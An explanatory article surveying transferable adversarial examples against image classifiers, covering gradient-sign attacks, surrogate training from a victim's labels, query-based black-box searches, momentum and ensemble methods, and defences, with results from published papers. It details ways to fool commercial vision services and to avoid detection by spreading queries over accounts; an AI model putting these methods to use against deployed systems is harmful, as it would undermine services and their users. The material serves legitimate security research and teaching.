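# Transferable adversarial examples and the competitions that tested them

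## What is a transferable adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, to make a machine learning model give a wrong answer. Much of the research concerns images. An attacker changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts a person hardly notices, and a model that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered copy. Many of these images also fool models the attacker has never seen, and researchers call such examples transferable.

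Transfer matters for security because it lets an attacker fool a model, called the victim model, without obtaining a copy of it. The attacker computes the altered picture on a different model that they control, then submits the picture to the victim. The model the attacker controls is called the surrogate model, though many papers call it the substitute or source model.

The meaning of "adversarial example" has changed over time. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, recalls coining the term for pictures with a small or imperceptible change, and notes that the field has no standard definition. He prefers the definition in OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), which covers any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. Under this definition, the change need not be small and the attack need not succeed. Including failed attacks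 is useful because, if only successful ones counted, every model would by definition have a 100% error rate on adversarial examples.

### The classifier, its loss and the gradient

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list. A digital colour picture stores each pixel as three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. A neural network passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic, controlled by adjustable numbers called weights, to compute a probability for each label. The classifier outputs the most probable label. The experiments repeatedly use two collections of labelled pictures, MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes).

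Training needs a measure of how wrong an answer is, and the loss provides it. The usual choice for classifiers is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label:

J(x, y) = −log p(y | x)

Here x is the picture and y the label. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.01, it is 4.6. During training, a computer works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value instead. The result is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, a list with one number for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing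 gradients, produces the whole list in one pass. To raise the loss, the attacker slightly brightens the values with positive entries and darkens those with negative ones.

### How much the attacker may change, and to what end

The alteration must be limited, or the attacker could swap one photograph for another. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), and in most of this research it caps the change to any single pixel value. With ε = 16 on the scale of 0 to 255, a value of 100 can become anything from 84 to 116. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, used budgets of 16 or less because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

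The main alternative is to cap the Euclidean distance between the two pictures, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This rule lets an attacker make large changes to a few values. On a scale of 0 to 1, changing each of the 150,528 values in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels by 4/255 gives a Euclidean distance of about 6.1. Turning 37 values from fully dark to fully bright gives about the same distance.

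Goodfellow favours the maximum-change rule for this reason, and illustrates it with a small example from MNIST. A 4 and a 9 were only 2.83 apart in Euclidean distance, while a 4 with random noise added, still plainly a 4, was 4.8 from its original. The maximum-change measure put the two cases in the right order, with 0.3 for the noise and 0.76 for the closest pair of different digits. The budget has to guarantee that the correct label stays the same, so that researchers can score an attack without asking a person to look at every picture. Goodfellow also makes clear that the rule defines a game for basic research, and that a real attacker has no reason to follow it.

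An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong label the attacker chose. The difference is large on ImageNet, because many of its 1,000 classes are similar and an untargeted attack may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another. An intruder trying to get past a face recognition system at a door needs a targeted attack, because the system has to recognise them as someone with permission to enter.

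### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the victim model, including its weights, and can compute its gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither the weights nor the gradient. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) divide black-box attacks by whether the attacker can query the model. An attacker with queries submits inputs and observes the outputs, which may be a full set of probabilities or only the top label, and can then use them to train a surrogate that imitates the victim. An attacker without queries learns nothing from the victim before the attack and has to make images that fool most models.

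Papers have used "black-box" inconsistently, as Goodfellow complained in 2018, so a black-box success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what access the attacker had. He added that the outcome also depends on who moves first. If the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender can train on its output and usually wins. When the defender commits first, the attacker can adapt, which Goodfellow gave as the main reason the problem was still unsolved.

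### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest attack relies on many small changes adding up to a large one. A simple classifier might multiply each pixel value by a weight and add the results to get a score, which is positive for one label and negative for the other. If the attacker may change each value by at most ε, the way to raise the score most is to add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative. Together, these changes raise the score by ε·m·n, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign. To lower the score instead, the attacker swaps the additions and subtractions.

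For the same picture, with 150,528 values, an average weight of 0.001 and a change of 4/255 per value, the score moves by 150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255, or about 2.4. If the classifier uses the usual logistic curve to turn scores into probabilities, lowering a score of 1.2 to about −1.2 cuts the probability of the right label from 77% to 24%. Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect because its changes to the score mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of exactly 0.001, randomly adding or subtracting 4/255 at each value typically moves the score by 0.006, nearly four hundred times less.

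Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave this argument and carried it over to neural networks. A network is not a weighted sum, but close to any given picture its loss behaves roughly like one, with the gradient in the role of the weights. The best perturbation for that approximation is

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

where ∇J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, y the correct label, and "sign" replaces each entry by +1 or −1 (or 0, if the entry is 0). This is the fast gradient sign method, and it costs a single gradient computation. In their demonstration on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier of the time, a change the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image file was enough to alter the label. For a targeted attack, one puts the desired label in place of y and subtracts the term, which lowers the loss for that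 label.

One large step relies on the approximation holding all the way to the edge of the budget, and often it does not. The iterated form takes many small steps and computes a new gradient after each:

x₀ = x

xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇J(xₙ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and "Clip" keeps each value within ε of its original and between 0 and 255. With ε = 16, a value that began at 250 must stay between 234 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues introduced this version as the basic iterative method, with a step size of 1 and, for ε = 16, 20 steps. A common variant, called projected gradient descent, starts from a random point within ε of the clean picture instead of from the picture itself.

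### The discovery of transfer

Gradient-based attacks on classifiers go back to 2013, when Battista Biggio and colleagues published one. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), the paper that made the subject famous, followed some months later. Szegedy and colleagues used a slow general-purpose optimisation routine to search for the smallest perturbation, in Euclidean distance, that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. The method worked on every network they tried. They showed a set of altered photographs that were hard to tell from the originals, and AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet network, classified them all as an ostrich.

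Szegedy and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations depend on the details of one training run. They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST into two halves, trained two networks of different shapes on the first half and a third network on the second, then tested digits altered to fool one network on the others. Digits altered to fool one of the first-half networks raised the other's error to 26.2%. The second-half network's error was only 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar strength. That effect is small, but the perturbations were the smallest that would fool the network they were computed on. When the researchers enlarged them by roughly half, the two errors rose to 98% and 43%, while equally strong noise kept errors below 3%. With the enlarged perturbations, error between networks from different halves ranged from 22% to 50%, depending on the pair. These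 were small networks reading digits, but those from different halves had no training images in common, so memorised quirks of particular images could not explain their shared mistakes.

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that this happens because models that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so a direction that harms one tends to harm another. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) extended the finding beyond neural networks to quite different kinds of model, such as decision trees, and to two commercial services.

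The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made on a surrogate that also fool the victim. It depends on which pictures are counted. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) counted only pictures that the surrogate labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The paper also reported the victim's error rate on all altered pictures, including those that did not fool the surrogate. The table gives both measures, at a budget of 16, for two copies of Inception v3, an ImageNet network, that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images.

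| Attack computed on the surrogate | Surrogate's error | Victim's error | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Iterated, untargeted | 78% | 51% | 46% |
| Iterated, aimed at the least likely label | 100% | 32% | 13% |

The attack that never failed on the surrogate transferred worst. The victim's 32% error rate overstates the attack's success, since a standard Inception v3 in the same study misclassified about 22% of clean images. The study also counts any mistake by the victim as a transfer, even when the attack aims at a particular label. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues concluded from these results that one-step attacks were the best choice against an unseen model. Researchers had not yet begun to design iterated attacks specifically for transfer. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a survey from February 2026,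 sorts more than a hundred transfer attacks into six families.

### Adversarial training and gradient masking

The most direct defence is adversarial training, which involves repeatedly generating adversarial examples against the current model and training it to label them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues used it on MNIST and reduced the error on digits altered by the fast gradient sign method from 89.4% to 17.9%. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues raised accuracy against a one-step attack with a budget of 16 from 29.5% to 73.9%, but accuracy after the same kind of training was 1.5% against the iterated attack aimed at the least likely label.

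Other defences only appear to work, because they block the attacker's method without removing the weakness it exploits. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the name gradient masking for this. For example, a defender might replace a network's smooth functions with hard thresholds, so that the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The fast gradient sign method then has no gradient to use. But the boundary between labels stays roughly where it was, so small changes can still move a picture across it.

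Transfer lets an attacker fool a model without using its gradient. *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, a 2017 cleverhans blog post, describes a thought experiment in which the attacker trains a smooth model, computes adversarial examples on it and uses them against the defended model, which very often misclassifies them too.

Adversarial training can also cause gradient masking. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, a digit classifier trained against pixel changes of 0.15, on a scale of 0 to 1, misread 10% of digits under a direct attack with a budget of 0.3, but 39% when the attacker computed the perturbations on a surrogate. With training against changes of 0.3, the error rates were nearly equal, at 0.9% and 1.3%, so the larger training budget gave the model some real resistance to this attack. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) also found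 that models trained on one-step attacks made more errors on transferred examples than on examples computed from their own gradients. An attacker with full knowledge of a model should do at least as well as one without it. If the transferred attack does better, the direct attack was too weak to measure the model's robustness, so *Ensemble Adversarial Training* advises researchers to test every defence with both.

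## How can an attacker fool a model without seeing inside it?

An attacker who cannot obtain the victim's weights can compute the altered picture on existing surrogate models, or train a new surrogate on labels collected from the victim. Without a surrogate, they can improve the picture by trial and error, one query at a time. These methods require different prior knowledge and different numbers of queries, from none to more than a million for a single picture.

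### Transfer without queries

Early transfer experiments mostly used small pictures such as handwritten digits. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested whether adversarial examples also transfer between large ImageNet networks, and whether the other networks give the same wrong label the attacker chose. They downloaded trained versions of GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and three ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers. They drew 100 photographs that all five networks labelled correctly and hand-picked a target label for each that was unrelated in meaning to the correct one.

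Their main untargeted attack adjusted the pixels over 100 steps to raise the loss, with no fixed cap on the change. They then measured the change as a root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared change to the pixel values. Changes below 2, on a scale of 0 to 255, fooled the surrogate but transferred poorly, so the researchers took larger steps and ended with changes of about 23. These pictures fooled the surrogate every time and the other networks between 61% and 95% of the time, depending on the pair. The conditions were generous, since an attacker who could change each pixel value by at most 16 could not make such pictures. A root mean square cannot exceed the largest single change.

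Targeted attacks fared far worse. The surrogate gave every picture its target label, but no other network gave that label to more than 4% of them, and larger changes to the pictures did not help. To find out why, Liu and colleagues mapped the labels around one photograph. They changed it along VGG-16's gradient and along a random perpendicular direction, and recorded each network's label at every point. The region with the correct label had much the same outline for all five networks, but far from the photograph their wrong labels differed. A targeted attack therefore has to reach a region that may lie elsewhere for each network, rather than just leave the shared region as an untargeted attack does. Each map also contained at most 21 of the 1,000 labels, so one large step along the gradient had little chance of reaching any particular label.

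Liu and colleagues reasoned that a picture that fools several models is more likely to fool another, and computed their pictures on several surrogates at once. This is an ensemble attack. With k surrogates and a target label t, it looks for the picture x that minimises

−log(α₁p₁(t | x) + … + αₖpₖ(t | x))

where pᵢ(t | x) is the probability that surrogate i gives to the target label, and the weights α add up to 1. The researchers weighted all surrogates equally. They left out each of the five networks in turn, attacked the other four, and tested the result on the one they had left out.

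| Network left out | Untargeted: pictures it mislabelled | Targeted: pictures it gave the target label |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 100% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 99% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 98% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 94% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 95% | 11% |

The untargeted pictures needed smaller changes than before, about 17, and the targeted ones needed larger changes, about 30. When the victim was a ResNet, the surrogates still included two closely related models, which may explain the higher targeted rates. The figures for VGG-16 and GoogLeNet are probably a better guide to how an attack would perform on an unfamiliar model.

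The same study tried the pictures on Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service. The researchers knew nothing about its model or training data. They submitted 400 finished adversarial examples, half of them targeted, and most of the untargeted ones fooled the service. Among the targeted pictures, Clarifai returned labels unrelated to the true content for 57% of those made on VGG-16 alone and 76% of those made on four networks. It returned labels close to the target for 2% and 18% respectively. The researchers judged closeness by eye because Clarifai's labels differed from ImageNet's. For example, they counted "window, wall, old, decoration, design" as close for a picture of a viaduct altered towards "window screen".

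### A surrogate trained on the victim's answers

Liu and colleagues could download networks trained on the same kind of photographs as their victims. Papernot and his co-authors showed in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* how to manage without such networks or a large labelled dataset, by having the victim label the training data. The attacker needs only the top label for each query. For a model that reads digits, the procedure runs as follows:

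1. Collect a few seed images, such as ten examples of each digit.
2. Choose a network design that suits the task.
3. Send the images to the victim and record its labels.
4. Train the surrogate on the labelled images.
5. Make a new image from each existing one, add the new images to the set, and return to step 3.

The new images in step 5 come from the formula

x_new = x + λ · sign(∇F_c(x))

where c is the label that the victim gave to x, F_c is the surrogate's output for that label, and λ is the step size, 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1. The formula moves each image in a direction in which the surrogate's output changes quickly. Labels for such images help the surrogate to learn where the victim's decision boundaries lie, the boundaries between one label and another. When the researchers tried random noise instead, the surrogate failed to learn. After several rounds the attacker computes adversarial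 examples on the surrogate, here with the fast gradient sign method, and sends them to the victim.

The first victim was a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online service that trained models on its customers' data. The researchers uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits and got a classifier with 94.97% accuracy, whose design they could not see. They trained one surrogate from 150 MNIST test images and another from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. After six rounds, the surrogates classified only 81% and 67% of test digits correctly. With a perturbation budget of 0.3, the victim misclassified 84.24% of the altered digits from the first surrogate and 78.72% of those from the second. A surrogate can evidently classify digits poorly and still share enough of the victim's decision boundaries for an attack to work.

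The set doubles each round, so 100 seeds grow to 800 images after three rounds and 6,400 after six, and each image requires one query. To slow this growth, the researchers extended only 400 randomly chosen images per round after the third, so six rounds took only 2,000 queries. They also reversed the sign of the step from time to time, which improved the surrogate. The table gives the share of altered digits that classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misread, again with a budget of 0.3. Amazon's documentation indicated that its service also used logistic regression, the simple weighted-sum type of classifier.

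| Queries | Amazon, neural network surrogate | Amazon, logistic regression surrogate | Google, neural network surrogate | Google, logistic regression surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

These victims were easier to fool than the companies' names suggest. The researchers had trained all of them on MNIST through the companies' services, so none was a company's own product. The budget of 0.3 was also large, equal to about 77 on the scale of 0 to 255 and nearly five times the 16 common on ImageNet. At the same budget, 64% to 69% of altered traffic signs fooled a victim that the researchers had trained on their own machine. That test started from 500 or 1,000 seeds, and with the same doubling, 1,000 seeds grow to 64,000 queries.

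Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) reviewed 164 black-box attacks in *SoK* and concluded that this way of training surrogates fails on complex image classification. Newer methods for copying a model can handle more complex tasks, but one needs at least 4 million queries to copy a model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

### Searching with confidence scores

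Many services return a confidence score with each label, and an attacker can use the scores to estimate the victim's gradient without any surrogate. They raise one pixel value by a small amount h, then lower it by the same amount, and compare the two losses:

∂J/∂xᵢ ≈ (J(x + h·eᵢ) − J(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here eᵢ stands for a change to pixel value i alone. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used this estimate to build an attack and explained why the plain version is impractical. A picture for Inception v3 has 268,203 values, so one full gradient requires 536,406 queries. At 20 milliseconds per query, that would take about three hours for a single step, and a targeted attack can take hundreds of steps. They therefore updated a few values at a time, started with the most important pixels, and reduced the number of values to search over.

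An attacker can estimate the gradient with fewer queries by changing all the pixel values at once. In *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues added random noise to the whole picture many times and inferred the gradient from how the scores changed. They reported needing 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier methods. The revised version, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), also covers models that return only some of the scores or none. Both versions report a targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that does not give scores for every label. The attack starts with a picture of the target class and gradually changes it towards the picture the attacker wants to disguise, while the service keeps returning the target label. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and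 efficient* (2019) estimates that one such picture took about 20,000 queries.

Later attacks stopped using the gradient. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) picked one direction at a time from a fixed set and tried adding it to the picture or subtracting it, using the model's scores to decide. Their code was fewer than 20 lines long.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) also relies on guesses, but chooses ones that suit image networks. The attack first covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which changes every colour value by +ε or −ε. It then picks a square at a random position and resets the change to each colour within it to +ε or −ε. After each change, the attacker queries the victim and computes the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. The attacker keeps the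 change if this margin shrinks, and stops once it is negative, because the victim then predicts the wrong label.

The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule. If the first ones cover 5% of a picture 224 pixels wide, they shrink from 50 pixels across to 3 over all eight reductions. On ImageNet, the untargeted attack needed between a third and just over half as many queries as the best earlier attack of its kind. Gradient masking does not stop the attack, because the attack never uses a gradient.

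### Walking along the decision boundary

Some models return only a label, and a small change to the picture usually leaves that label the same, so the attacker learns little from it. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) addresses this with the Boundary Attack, which starts from a picture that already has a wrong label, such as random noise. A targeted attack starts from a real picture of the target class. The attack then moves towards the original picture while keeping the wrong label.

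In each round, the attack first takes a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original unchanged, and queries the victim. If the label is still wrong, it takes a small step towards the original and queries again. It undoes any step that brings back the correct label. Close up, the boundary is almost flat, so about half of the sideways steps should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the steps are too long and the attack shortens them. The attack has converged when it can no longer move closer to the original.

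On three ImageNet networks, Brendel and colleagues produced adversarial examples that were closer to the originals than those of the Carlini and Wagner attack, a strong white-box method, and slightly further away than those of DeepFool, another white-box method. Their attack used about 1.2 million queries per picture on ResNet-50, while DeepFool needed 7 evaluations of the network and 37 gradient computations. An attacker can stop much earlier, though. In one targeted example, a picture that began as a Dalmatian looked like a tiger cat to people after about 10,000 queries, and the network still labelled it a Dalmatian. That is still ten times the 1,000 queries per picture that a 2018 contest allowed.

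Brendel and colleagues also tested the Boundary Attack on defensive distillation, a defence that masks gradients by training a second network on the first one's outputs. The fast gradient sign method failed against the defended networks, but the Boundary Attack succeeded. On MNIST it needed only slightly larger changes to the images than without the defence. On CIFAR-10 the changes were about one and a half times as large, so the defence may have given some real protection there.

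They then attacked two of Clarifai's models, one for brand names and one for celebrities, without using the models' scores. They showed five successful examples for each model but gave no success rate. The models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks, and some of the altered pictures had slightly visible noise.

Researchers have since tried to use fewer queries on each step. A label-only attacker often has to decide which of two directions reaches the boundary sooner, and measuring both distances precisely takes many queries. *ADBA* (2024) replaces the precise measurements with an approximate boundary just accurate enough to compare the two directions. In tests on six ImageNet models, it outperformed four earlier label-only attacks.

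### Starting from a transferred picture

An attacker with both surrogates and queries can combine them. In a simple version, Suya and colleagues computed adversarial examples on four surrogates, then ran Square Attack only on the pictures whose examples failed to transfer. This took 117 queries per picture on average, compared with 2,317 for Square Attack alone, and both had a 100% success rate. ODS-RGF, a published attack that uses the surrogates' gradients to guide its search, needed 1,242 queries and succeeded on 97.7% of pictures. The number of queries in the combined attack varied widely, because pictures whose examples transferred needed almost none and the rest needed a search. If those searches also averaged 2,317 queries, only about one picture in twenty needed one. Other hybrids use the victim's answers to retrain the surrogates or to adjust their weights in an ensemble.

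### Knowledge, queries and detection

The query counts in the table come from different models and budgets, so they show only rough orders of magnitude.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Queries | What reaches the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from existing surrogates | Models trained on similar pictures | None before the attack | Only the finished picture |
| Surrogate trained on the victim's labels | Seed images and top labels | 800 to 6,400 in total, for digits | A batch of synthetic images |
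| Square Attack | Confidence scores | About 2,300 per picture | Many variants of one picture |
| Boundary Attack | Top labels and a starting picture | About 10,000 to 1.2 million per picture | Many more variants of one picture |
| Transfer followed by Square Attack | Surrogates and confidence scores | 117 per picture on average | Few variants for most pictures, many for some |

An attacker who has trained a surrogate can use it to alter many pictures without querying the target again, whereas a search has to start again for every picture. In the Amazon and Google tests, the researchers altered 10,000 digits after as few as 800 queries.

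An attack's success depends heavily on how much of the model's output a service reveals. In targeted tests by Suya and colleagues, the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time within 10,000 queries, while attacks with all the scores succeeded almost every time. Most commercial services return scores for only the top few labels, yet the review found just one published attack designed for that case. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to use only the top score. The adapted version did better than the existing method but mostly did worse than an attack that used only the label, so researchers had not yet found a good way to use partial scores.

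An attacker who relies on transfer alone has to guess how long to run the attack. In the same review, running one targeted attack for longer raised its success on an unseen network from under 20% to nearly 80%. But an untargeted attack on an adversarially trained network did best after about ten steps. In both settings the attack fooled the surrogates almost at once, so the attacker could not use their labels to decide when to stop.

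Rate limits, fees and the risk of raising suspicion restrict how many queries an attacker can send. Searches are the easiest to detect, because a service that compares recent uploads could notice thousands of near-copies of one picture. Papernot and his co-authors argued that attackers could stay hard to detect by spreading their queries over many accounts, though they did not test this against a detector. An attacker faces none of these limits when the model runs on their own hardware in an encrypted enclave, a protected part of the processor that hides the weights.

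## How are perturbations made to transfer more often?

An attack that takes a single large step along the gradient underfits the surrogate, and with a perturbation budget of 16 it often fails to fool even the surrogate. Taking many small steps fools the surrogate almost every time, but it also exploits peculiarities of the surrogate's loss that other networks do not share.

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, called the first problem underfitting and the second overfitting, by analogy with training. A perturbation that depends on the quirks of one network does badly on new networks, just as a network that has memorised its training pictures does badly on new pictures. Many later methods take a known remedy for overfitting in training and apply it to the attack.

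### Momentum

Dong and colleagues borrowed momentum, a standard technique for steadying the training of networks. Their attack keeps a running total g of the gradients from all steps so far, and moves each pixel value according to the sign of that total:

g₀ = 0

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(xₜ, y) / ‖∇J(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

Here ‖∇J‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all the gradient's entries. The gradients vary greatly in size from step to step, and dividing by this sum puts them on a common scale. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total is kept at each step. With μ = 0 the attack is the basic iterative method, and with μ = 1 it adds up all the gradients with equal weight. The step size α is the budget divided by the number of steps, so ten steps of 1.6 cannot exceed a budget of 16.

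Suppose the scaled gradients for one pixel value over three steps are +0.6, −0.2 and +0.5, and each step changes the value by 1.6. The plain method moves up, down and up again, and ends 1.6 above the start. With μ = 1, the running totals are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9. All three are positive, so the momentum method moves up every time and ends 4.8 above the start.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that all the networks in the study labelled correctly. The table shows how many of the altered pictures each network mislabelled when Inception v3 was the surrogate. The budget was 16, and the iterated attacks ran for ten steps.

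| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| Iterated, no momentum | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| Iterated, with momentum | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

Adding momentum to the iterated attack more than doubled its success rate against all three victim networks and required no extra gradient computations. It was much less effective against three networks trained with ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples made on other models to the training data. These networks mislabelled between 7.8% and 15.2% of the same pictures.

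Dong and colleagues give two explanations for why momentum helps. The first is that the plain attack easily gets stuck in small regions near a photograph where one network's label changes but other networks' labels do not, while steadier steps can carry the picture through them. Consistent with this, successive steps pointed in more similar directions with momentum than without. The second is that steadier steps add up to a larger change. In the example above, the momentum method moves the pixel value three times as far under the same cap. Momentum also helped when the researchers capped the Euclidean distance instead, but steadier steps travel further under that rule too, so the experiment does not show how much each explanation contributes.

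Momentum reduces overfitting but does not eliminate it. Dong and colleagues tried one to ten steps and found that the plain attack's success on unseen networks gradually fell, while the momentum attack's success stayed high. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, ran three momentum attacks for longer. All three transferred best within about ten steps, and further steps could make transfer worse. The most successful of the three computes each gradient slightly ahead of the current picture, at the point the picture would reach by following only the previous gradient. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it fooled Inception v3 on 66.0% of pictures, compared with 55.8% for ordinary momentum.

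### Several surrogates at once

Liu and colleagues had attacked several surrogates together by averaging the probabilities they gave to a label. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits instead. These are the raw scores that a network computes for each label, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. For K surrogates with logits l₁ to l_K, and weights w that add up to 1, the attack uses

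l(x) = w₁l₁(x) + … + w_K l_K(x)

and then applies the softmax and the cross-entropy loss to l(x) as if it came from a single network.

Averaging the surrogates' logits captures an attack's progress better than averaging their probabilities, because probabilities barely change when a model is very confident. With only two labels, a lead of 12 for the correct logit gives a probability of 99.9994%, and a lead of 7 gives 99.91%. An attack that cuts one surrogate's lead from 12 to 7 therefore barely changes the average probability, but the average logit reflects the full reduction.

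Dong and colleagues left out each of four networks in turn and used momentum to attack the other three. The table compares the success of the three averaging methods with that of the best single surrogate from the earlier test.

| Network left out | Best single surrogate | Three, averaging probabilities | Three, averaging losses | Three, averaging logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 69.8% | 83.3% | 81.9% | 87.9% |
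| Inception v4 | 62.1% | 77.4% | 72.5% | 81.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 54.9% | 73.9% | 70.8% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 50.6% | 67.0% | 65.2% | 69.6% |

Most of the gain came from adding surrogates. Averaging probabilities over three networks added 13 to 19 percentage points to the best single-surrogate result, and averaging logits instead added another 3 to 5. Ensembles also helped against the three networks with ensemble adversarial training. When each was attacked using the other six networks in the study as surrogates, two of which had been trained the same way, the three mislabelled 37.6%, 40.3% and 23.3% of pictures. Attacks that combined momentum with averaged logits won both attack contests in 2017.

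*Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) tested attacks on seven victim networks of different designs and found that success rose with the number of surrogates. One type of curve fitted all the victims and attack goals, though its coefficients differed between them. The attacker's loss fell exponentially, so each additional surrogate removed roughly the same fraction of the remaining loss. In small ensembles, success varied widely depending on which surrogates were chosen, so the curve describes an average and cannot predict how well a particular set of three or four will work.

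*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) found a similar pattern for targeted attacks that also query the victim model. On 100 images, ensembles of 10 and 20 surrogates succeeded more often than ensembles of 4, and attacks with 10 surrogates succeeded 98% of the time against DenseNet-121.

An attacker who can use only one surrogate may do better with a simple network than a modern one. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared 14 attacks across many ImageNet networks. For 8 of the 14, adversarial examples made on AlexNet, one of the simplest networks tested, transferred best, while those made on complex networks such as DenseNet-201 were among the worst. AlexNet was also the hardest network to fool with transferred examples for 8 of the 14 attacks.

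### Random resizing

People often train image networks on shifted, cropped or resized copies of each picture so that the networks do not depend on the exact position of every pixel. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) uses the same idea in an attack. At each step, with probability p, the attack resizes the current picture to a random size and pads it with zeros at random positions. It computes the gradient on this transformed copy, then applies the change to the untransformed picture.

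A perturbation that depends on each pixel lining up with a particular part of the surrogate stops working when the picture shifts. Over many randomly resized copies, such changes tend to cancel out, while changes that survive resizing accumulate. The attack transforms the picture with probability p at each step. At p = 0 it is the ordinary iterated attack, while at p = 1 it uses only transformed copies, fooling the surrogate less often but transferring much better. The researchers also tried rotations and flips, and found that resizing with padding worked best.

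*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* reports results from TransferAttack, a benchmark that runs more than a hundred attacks on the same pictures. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, adding random resizing to a momentum attack raised its success rate from 57.9% to 71.0% on VGG-16 and from 14.5% to 27.5% on ViT, a vision transformer. Vision transformers are a harder test of transfer because they process a picture as a set of patches and differ considerably in design from ResNet-50.

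Researchers have since tried many other transformations, such as shifting the picture (as in the translation-invariant attack), scaling its brightness, mixing in a faint copy of another picture, or cutting the picture into blocks and shuffling them.

### Features inside the network

The attacks described so far all compute their loss from the network's output, which depends on how that network separates its classes. The layers before the output compute features, which are numbers that represent patterns in the picture. Early layers respond mostly to colours and textures, and later ones to more complex patterns. Different networks tend to have more in common in their features than in their outputs.

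Huang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability*, start from a finished adversarial example x′ and choose one inner layer of the surrogate. If F(x) stands for the features at that layer, the difference F(x′) − F(x) shows the direction in which the first attack pushed them. The second stage looks for a new picture x″, within the same budget, that pushes them further the same way. One version does this by maximising

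(F(x″) − F(x)) · (F(x′) − F(x))

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The first attack supplies a direction that leads to a wrong label, and the second stage spends the budget on the largest possible change at a layer whose features other networks are likely to share. *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020) also describes larger disturbances in the middle layers as generally going with higher transfer.

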